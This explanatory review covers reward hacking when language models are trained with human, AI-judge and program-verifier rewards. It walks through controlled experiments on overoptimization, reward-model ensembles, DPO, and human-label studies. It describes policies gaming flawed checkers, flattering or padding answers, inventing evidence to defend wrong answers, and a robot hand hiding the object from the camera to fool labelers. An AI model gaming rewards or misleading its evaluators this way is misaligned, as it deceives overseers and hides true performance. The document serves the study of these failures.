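# Training One Policy on Human, AI-Judge and Verifier Rewards: What the Controlled Experiments Show

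## What these experiments hold fixed, and how they measure gaming

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it late in training, once a model can write fluent text. The score, or reward, usually comes from people who rate the responses, a second language model that judges them, or a program that compares answers with a key or runs tests on code. All three make mistakes, and training also favours responses that score well by mistake, so a model can get better at earning reward without getting better at the task. Many papers call this reward hacking, also known as reward gaming.

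One group of experiments tests whether it matters where the reward comes from. Researchers train several copies of one model, each on a different reward, and then measure all the copies in the same way. Each training run, or set of runs that differ only in their random seeds, is one arm of the experiment, as in a drug trial.

Developers' reports on their own models cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data and reward at once. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of the same model after reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The gap suggests that reinforcement learning increased gaming, but no copy of DeepSeek-V3 went through the same training with a different reward, so the comparison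 cannot show how much of the rise the reward caused.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) uses a cleaner design. Zhang trained the same small code-writing model in two arms, with the same 250 programming exercises, five seeds and amount of computing. In one arm, the model was rewarded for passing the tests that came with each exercise, about three on average, and in the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred. Since only the tests differed, Zhang could attribute a difference in outcome to them.

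### From policy to reward

Researchers call the model in training the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks an action in each situation. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply the term to language models. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a response more or less likely by changing those probabilities.

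In each training step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the reward source scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the better-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely. This update does not depend on why a response scored well. The next step starts from the updated policy.

The training loop needs a sensible starting point, usually a checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations. In a controlled comparison, every arm starts from the same checkpoint, because otherwise a difference in starting skill could be mistaken for an effect of the reward.

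*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of reward: learned reward models, AI judges and fixed rules. People don't score the responses directly because training uses far more of them than it is practical to have people read. Instead, developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a reward model to predict them. They usually assume that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, and a difference of 0 to a 50% chance. The trained model then scores everything the policy writes.

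An arm labeled "human feedback" therefore often includes both humans and a model, and gaming in it may come from either. For this reason, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether a response is correct, whether a person under time pressure approves it, and what score the training signal gives it. In their programming experiment, the training signal used no human labels. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a handful of simple tests.

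An AI judge is a language model instructed to score or compare responses. Its judgments can reward the policy directly or replace human labels in training a reward model. Some judges receive the correct answer along with the response. A reference-free judge receives only the question and the response, so it has to assess whether the answer is right without a correct answer to compare it to.

Verifiers check a response against something fixed, such as an answer key or a set of tests. A rule-based verifier does this with a program, for example by matching the final answer to a key or by running tests. A model-based verifier is halfway between a program and a judge, because it gives the key to a language model and asks whether the response agrees with it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends program-checked rewards wherever the task allows them, partly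 because a program gives the same score every time and partly because a policy finds flaws to exploit more easily in a learned reward model. But Zhang points out that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program on every attempt, so the error never averages out.

### GRPO and the distance from the start

Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores several responses to one prompt against each other. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a policy writes eight answers and a verifier gives two of them a reward of 1 and the other six 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected answer about −0.58. The update then pushes each answer's probability up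 or down according to its weight. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the right one. If the verifier accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Researchers track how far training has moved a policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. Many developers subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy near its start, although Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent projects with rule-based rewards have dropped this penalty because it slows training. KL divergence is an imperfect measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward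 Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which set the pattern for much of this work, found that two methods of optimizing against the same reward model used very different amounts of KL divergence, and argued that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Two arms of an experiment can also finish the same number of steps at very different distances from the start, which makes them harder to compare.

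### Proxy, gold and the two kinds of mistake

The policy trains on a proxy reward. To check whether a rise in the proxy reflects real improvement, experimenters compare it with a more trusted measure, the gold reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a gold reward as one that perfectly quantifies a user's preferences. No experiment has one, so experimenters use substitutes. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, which let them measure overoptimization, the stage of training at which the proxy still rises while the gold reward falls. Wen and colleagues used an answer key and full sets of tests. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used a panel of three leading language models, which they treat as a stronger reference and not as ground truth.

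Researchers have to check how far a gold measure can be trusted, and these checks tend to be small. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an AI judge as its gold measure. Two of the paper's authors graded responses from 24 evaluation steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they used the judge's rubrics, the check shows that the judge applies the rubrics much as a person would, but not whether the rubrics capture quality. Even a simple rule for extracting a final number makes occasional mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) rechecked 300 answers that such a rule had marked wrong and found that the rule was mistaken on 17.

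A reward source produces a false positive when it accepts a response that the gold measure counts as wrong, and a false negative when it rejects one that the gold measure counts as right. For example, a checker that compares strings produces a false negative if the answer key contains "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5". The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the source accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right responses that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, combines the two rates into the gap between the probability that a right response earns the reward (one minus the false-negative rate) and the probability that a wrong one does (the false-positive rate). The policy can learn from this gap. If it is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness.

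The size of the gap does not determine what happens in training, however. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which occur regardless of what the response looks like, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature of it. A policy cannot learn to trigger a random error. In one experiment they review, researchers flipped the reward on 40% of the questions, which leaves a gap of only 0.2, and the policy still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, researchers planted a single flaw in the checker, a false positive triggered by the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

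### A worked example

An AI judge rewards a policy for its answers to mathematics questions. The experimenters have the correct answers, but neither the judge nor the policy receives them. The experimenters test the policy on 100 questions (an invented number) before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted and right | 48 | 49 |
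| Accepted and wrong | 12 | 36 |
| Acceptance rate (proxy) | 60% | 85% |
| Accuracy (gold) | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 12 of 50, or 24% | 36 of 50, or 72% |
| False-negative rate | 2 of 50, or 4% | 1 of 50, or 2% |

The reward has risen by 25 points, but accuracy has not changed. Almost all of the gain comes from wrong answers that the judge now accepts, and the false-positive rate has tripled. The same judge is now grading different answers, so an error rate measured before training describes the judge only on the untrained policy's answers.

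Real runs can look much like this. When Wang trained a small model against a reference-free judge, the share of answers the judge accepted on a fixed set of test questions rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

A training log without the gold column would show none of it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. The verifier gives all accepted answers the same reward, so if a different subset of them were wrong, every reward, update and later response would be the same. No analysis of the log can tell the two situations apart, so someone has to check the correctness of at least some answers by other means. A log may contain hints, such as answers that suddenly become empty, but treating them as a sign of trouble already requires a judgment about which answers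 are correct.

### Honest error and gaming

Gaming is a rise in the proxy reward during training by means that do not raise the gold reward. The 12 wrong answers that the judge accepted before training are mistakes by the policy and the judge, not gaming. Moya and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which reward must rise while correctness falls, and the invented example would not meet it.

To separate the two, Wang divides the rise in the false-positive rate by the most it could have risen. In the example this gives (72 − 24) / (100 − 24), or about 63%. Reporting only the final rate of 72% would count errors that existed before training as effects of training.

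The distinction also matters for programs that check code. Zhang found that wrong programs passed the weak tests from the first steps of training, and that their share did not grow over 400 steps. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. At least for small models and short runs, the weak tests seem to have rewarded honest mistakes, which is different from a policy learning to look for the flaw. A count of false positives at the end of training would not distinguish the two. A policy can also game a reward without any intent, if the responses that happen to exploit a weakness become more frequent.

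### What gaming looks like

*EvalSafetyGap* argues that different mechanisms of gaming should not be combined into a single rate, and the experiments support this, since each reward source encourages a different kind of gaming.

Padding and flattery exploit the grader's preferences. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when they are long, confident or sycophantic (telling readers what they want to hear). A reward model trained on these people's judgments can learn the same preference. Some of this gaming is also hard to detect. *U-Space* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's internal activity to tell gamed responses from honest ones. Among 33 ways of cheating, those it separated least well included excessive politeness and plausible fabricated citations.

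Graders accept convincing wrong answers when they cannot easily check the result. In one of Wang's examples, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a much larger model than the policy, accepted the answer. People can be misled in the same way. After training on a human-derived reward, the policies that Wen and colleagues studied defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

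Other responses succeed because of a defect in the checker. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts a program's printed output as proof that the program works, so code that does not do the task can still earn the reward. AI judges have such defects too. Gupta and Joshi report that some approve a response consisting of a single colon, and that in one set of ten training runs against a judge, five collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. A person reading such output would notice at once, so this kind of gaming is comparatively easy to catch.

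The hardest false positives to count are correct outcomes reached by invalid means. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines puzzles in which a model must work out a general rule from labeled examples. The verifier checked only whether the model's output gave each example the right label, and the trained models stopped working out rules and used shortcuts that reproduced the labels. These outputs are false positives only if the gold measure requires more than the right labels. Otherwise they count as correct, and the accuracy figures don't reveal the shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about mathematics, where a right answer reached through faulty reasoning is an error only if the experimenter decides that the reasoning counts.

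## Learned reward models scored against a gold reward

To study a learned reward model's errors separately from human labeling errors, Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a large reward model. They treated its scores as the truth and used them to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the large model. The large model could score every response, whereas measuring the effect with people would have taken a very large number of paid judgments.

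### The set-up

All the models were from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller ones, which barely beat chance. The policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers always labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave 90,000 comparisons for training the proxies and 10,000 for testing them.

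In the main comparison, Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the proxy. Every run used the same 90,000 comparisons and the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already trained on human demonstrations. They then shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

They optimized against the proxy in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays fixed and writes n responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO that updates the policy in small steps. A larger n or a longer run gives the proxy's mistakes more chances to affect the result. In one of the paper's examples, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds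 water?" It picked "A sponge" out of ten responses, but out of 100 it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, n alone determines the divergence. It is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward R rose with d and then fell, and two formulas described the curves:

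- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β log d − β, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βe^(α/β − 1).

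The paper plots its fitted coefficients without listing them, so this example uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4, for both methods.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 1.25 | 4.48 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 1.56 | 20.1 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| d at which the whole gain is lost | 2.5 | 12.2 |

With these values, best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward when the proxy picks from about 12 responses, and the gold reward falls back to its starting value at about 1,400. β matters a lot in reinforcement learning because it appears in an exponent. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the best-of-n peak from 0.63 to 0.83, but the reinforcement learning peak from 1.79 to 3.09. The table does not show that reinforcement learning is better, since real runs have different coefficients for each method.

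The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions on new data up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted better than the alternatives. It cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but versions without this flaw either extrapolated worse or needed a third coefficient.

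Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to the proxy scoring responses unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent random noise in the proxy score would slow the rise in gold reward but not reverse it, at least for the bell-shaped noise they analysed. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score would partly select for high noise, so if noise made up half the variance of the proxy score, each extra proxy point would bring half a gold point on average.

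### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to less overoptimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. Optimizing against a small proxy therefore gave about the same early gains as optimizing against a large one, but began to lower the gold reward sooner.

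More labels helped too, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat guessing, and larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons to do better. Training on the same labels repeatedly made almost no difference. The average loss on test pairs was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, where guessing gives 0.693. One pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it down to 0.655.

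The larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster, although Gao and colleagues had expected it to. They compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends may not hold for models that can.

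The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy reward without improving the gold reward. Gao and colleagues note that this finding may depend on their training settings. Because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, comparing two arms at equal KL is only informative if both use the same optimizer.

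The formula also suggests a remedy, which the paper derives but does not test. Suppose developers collect new labels and retrain the proxy k times during a run, and each round covers a distance of d/k. If the coefficients stay the same, the rounds add up to d(α − β log d + β log k), which is β·d·log k more than a single round gives. This gain grows with d, so fresh labels would help most in long runs.

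### Ensembles and noisy labels

People label less consistently than a fixed model does. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put the agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. They repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with openly available models and, to imitate this disagreement, flipped 25% of the gold model's labels in half of the experiments. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Gold reward again rose and then fell, although with best-of-n sampling this was hard to observe without the flipped labels.

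Their main question was whether several proxies are harder to exploit than one. They trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose a bad response scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and an honest one scores 1.5 on all five. The bad response ranks higher on the average, by 2 to 1.5. The honest one ranks higher on the lowest score, by 1.5 to 1, and on the variance rule, by 1.5 to 0 if the multiple is 0.5.

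In best-of-n sampling with a proxy of 44 million parameters, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the simple average still overoptimized, while the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then performed noticeably worse. Without a large enough penalty, a policy trained against a single proxy wrote long, repetitive text. For example, its answer about the airport nearest to Seattle repeatedly called the airport a major hub.

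Training five large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a less compute-intensive alternative, a single reward model with three output layers, which reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. The proxy had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion.

Ensembles looked less effective once the labels came from people. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch that differed only in random seed, and turned each into five reward models. Within each task and size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But two reward models from different starting models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles that mixed starting models did better than ensembles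 whose members shared one, the kind Coste and colleagues had built.

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated gaming, because the members shared some errors. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too long when it was for general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The gold model may explain part of the difference between the two papers. If people's labels contain a bias, all members of an ensemble can learn it, and the policy can exploit it. In the synthetic design, any bias in the gold model's labels counts as the truth, so learning it is never an error.

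### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, measured relative to the starting policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization even though the policy has no separate proxy to exploit.

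"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Preference Optimization Algorithms" tests DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and each method was run with seven settings of the constraint that keeps the policy near its start. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its start grew. With a loose constraint, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest model hardly declined at all when trained with IPO.

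Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the first formula. The results support a rise and fall in win rate but don't determine the exact form of the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues explain how a policy can overoptimize even without a reward model. The comparisons cover a tiny share of all possible responses, and the training objective does little to constrain the rest. In their small example, there are three possible responses and the dataset contains two comparisons, one in which the first response beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. A policy that writes each of these two half the time achieves the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy that always writes the third response, which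 appears in neither comparison.

This experiment isolates the learning error less cleanly than the original design because people chose the preferred summaries and GPT-4 did the final scoring. Part of any decline could come from differences between human and GPT-4 preferences.

### How much optimization a set of labels supports

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of label count. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the largest achievable gain grows like the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

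The argument treats the gold rewards of possible responses as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within the budget K can gain at most σ√(2K) over the starting policy. The labels also limit the gain, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and provide no information about the quality of any others. The best of N random draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so this second limit is about σ√(2 log 2M), or less if only some of the responses suit a given prompt. The paper also proves that a well-chosen set of comparisons gets within a constant factor of these limits.

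The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5. If the rule holds exactly, the budget can also grow by 2.3. In best-of-n sampling, that means choosing from about ten times as many responses, but the maximum gain rises by only about 12%.

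The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than the proposed rule. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fit significantly better. The experiments leave little doubt that returns to extra labels diminish quickly, but the square root is less certain.

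The advice about the budget has less support than the rule for the gain, because the reported fits cover the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, and left policy training and human preferences to future work. They added labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the number of labels and the variety of prompts grew together.

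### Accuracy on test pairs and value as a reward

Developers usually choose between reward models by checking how well each predicts preferences it has not seen. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on test pairs are equally robust to optimization. Later results are mostly evidence against this. Among five of the proxy reward models that Coste and colleagues trained, the one with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. Rafailov and colleagues measured how accurately each DPO-trained policy ranked the preference pairs and found that, among models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relation to the quality of the summaries.

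In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The gold model then labeled training pairs for smaller AI judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges answered at once, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when the judges supplied rewards for training policies, those that answered at once produced a higher peak gold reward in seven of eight matched settings.

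In one such pair of runs, the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters. The policy trained with the quick judge peaked at a gold rating of 961 (an Elo score, calculated from wins and losses). The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The cause is unclear because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. A small follow-up with a different model as the gold judge was inconclusive overall, so the ranking may depend on the choice of gold judge.

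### Limits of a learned gold reward

Gao and colleagues' synthetic design measures a reward model's error exactly. The gold model produces all the labels and scores all the results, so any gap between the proxy and gold scores comes from what the proxy failed to learn.

The drawback is that the gold reward is itself a model and makes mistakes. In the riddle example, picking the best of 30,000 responses produced an answer about potholes that let water in and damage passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", so by the paper's measure the extra optimization improved the answer. Gao and colleagues include the example to show how noisy single questions are. The averages are much smoother, but averaging cannot remove a mistake that the gold model makes consistently.

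The gold model and the proxies may also make the same mistakes, since they come from one model family and the proxies learn from the gold model's labels. In a sign of this, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the response one reward model picked as best scored higher with reward models built on the same starting model than with those built on different ones. They therefore judged the results with PaLM 2, a Google model that had never seen the reward data, as well as with a larger reward model trained on the same data. Where errors overlap, the gold curve falls later and less steeply than real quality does. The same applies to the panels of language models used as the gold measure in later experiments with rubrics.

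Raychev and colleagues found that their gold model agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of new story pairs, all written by people. They caution that this result does not show how well the model judges stories from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with another model.

The largest omission from these experiments is human error. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between the proxy and the labels from the gap between the labels and what people want, and their experiment covers only the first. Coste and colleagues flip some labels, but at random, whereas people's mistakes are often systematic. If the people who labeled the gold model's training data preferred padded answers, the gold model may score those answers higher, and a policy that learned to pad its answers would appear to have improved.

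## Policies trained on live human labels

Having people label a policy's output brings back the human mistakes that a gold model leaves out, such as approving a bad response. Collecting the labels can also introduce errors, even when people judge well, if the developer asks about the wrong responses, discards some of the labels or records them incorrectly. Better labelers can fix only the errors of judgment.

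### Human labels, synthetic labels and the true reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. These tasks have an exact score, so the researchers could check results without a gold model. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one in which better things happened. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on its predictions while the contractors kept comparing new clips.

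In the human arm, people made 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. In a synthetic arm, a program made the comparisons and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Another arm trained directly on the true reward. Comparing the synthetic arm with the true-reward arm shows how much a policy loses by learning from a limited number of comparisons. The difference between the synthetic and human arms shows the effect of having people make the comparisons.

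The researchers also removed other clues to the goal. They blacked out the scores on the game screens and did not tell the policy when it lost a life or a game ended. They deleted a penalty for large motor forces from the true reward on the robotics tasks, because labelers cannot judge forces from a clip.

On the robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was half to fully as useful as a synthetic one. On Ant, a walking-robot task, human comparisons worked clearly better than synthetic ones. The instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guidance was more useful than the original reward's bonus for staying upright.

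On most of the games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may come from labeling errors, disagreement between contractors, or contractors' uneven pace, which could concentrate labels on a few situations. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true reward with a similar algorithm. A policy that acts at random seldom passes another car and so seldom earns any reward, but the labelers gave credit for getting closer to one.

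In the two tasks where people did clearly better, they gave the policy more guidance than the score did. This result concerns learning speed and does not show that people are harder to game than a score. The smaller differences are uncertain because each human-label result comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs. One of the researchers also labeled two of the robotics tasks. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), first had the policy imitate expert players and then trained it on comparisons, again using the game score as the check.

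### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same project, describes another robotics task, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. The labelers judged it from video, where depth is hard to estimate, and approved clips in which the hand covered the object because these looked like successful grasps. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object without grasping anything. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene so that labelers could judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

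A more careful evaluator might have made the same error of judgment, because the video lacked the information needed to tell the two cases apart. The example is an anecdote, and OpenAI gives no success rates or comparison with a policy trained on another reward. Later experiments with text measured how often evaluators accept wrong answers before and after training.

### Labels from the start or throughout training

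Even perfect labels can produce gaming if they are collected only at the start of training. Christiano and colleagues tested this with synthetic labels from a program that made every comparison correctly. In one arm they collected comparisons throughout training, and in another only at the beginning, when the policy was still playing badly. The reward model in the early-labels arm learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

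Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison with human labels and text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labelers from Scale AI picked the best of four responses to each prompt. In the offline arm, they judged only responses from the model before policy training. In the online arm, they also judged responses the policy produced during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run.

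Two of the tasks were to continue a passage from a book, either in a positive and happy tone or with vivid physical description. With 5,000 labels, the offline and online policies did equally well, and 20,000 labels brought no clear gain. For the happy continuations, the researchers also trained a policy on an automatic reward, a classifier trained to recognize positive product reviews. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human labels in 77% of cases, partly because the same labeling company supplied both the training labels and the final judgments.

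Timing seemed to matter more for summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. With 60,000 labels per arm, labelers preferred the online policy's summary for 64% of the Reddit posts and 65% of the news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) But the online policy trained on 60,000 Reddit labels lost to one trained on 30,000, by 60% to 40%. Since more labels should not make a policy worse, differences of this size between single runs may be largely chance. The summary and Pong results make it plausible that late labels help, but they don't show by how much.

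Collecting labels online also made it harder to check them. Scale AI tested its workers by mixing in questions whose answers trusted labelers had already agreed on. These test questions used the untrained model's responses, so they became distinguishable from the real ones as the policy changed. By the time the company identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels.

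### Summaries that copy

The summarization policies learned to copy. The online policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues call their models "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other preambles and chose which sentences to copy. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained policy's summary for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

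The paper offers two explanations. The first is that the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the untrained model already copied some of the time, so training reinforced the habit. This could happen without any mistake by the labelers, but it does not explain why they also preferred copied sentences to human summaries. The researchers suggest that some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since finding a sentence in the text is much easier than checking a paraphrase, and that the policy learned to pass this test.

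Labelers' choices also differed from the researchers'. On Reddit summaries, two of the researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. A researcher and a labeler agreed 46% of the time according to the main text, or 38% according to the appendix.

The researchers repeated the procedure starting with a model that had first learned to imitate human summaries. They also checked the accuracy of 30 summaries of each kind themselves.

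| | Started from the plain language model | Started from a model that imitates human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied, Reddit | 71% | 6% |
| Whole sentences copied, news | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, Reddit | 26 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, news | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Preferred by labelers, Reddit | 80% | 20% |
| Preferred by labelers, news | 74% | 26% |

Whether the copying counts as gaming depends on the gold measure. The copier was more accurate, so by that measure the labelers were right to prefer it. But the researchers wanted summaries that condense a text in new words, and by that standard the labels rewarded the wrong thing. The table also shows that the starting model strongly affected how much a policy copied, even with the same labeling process.

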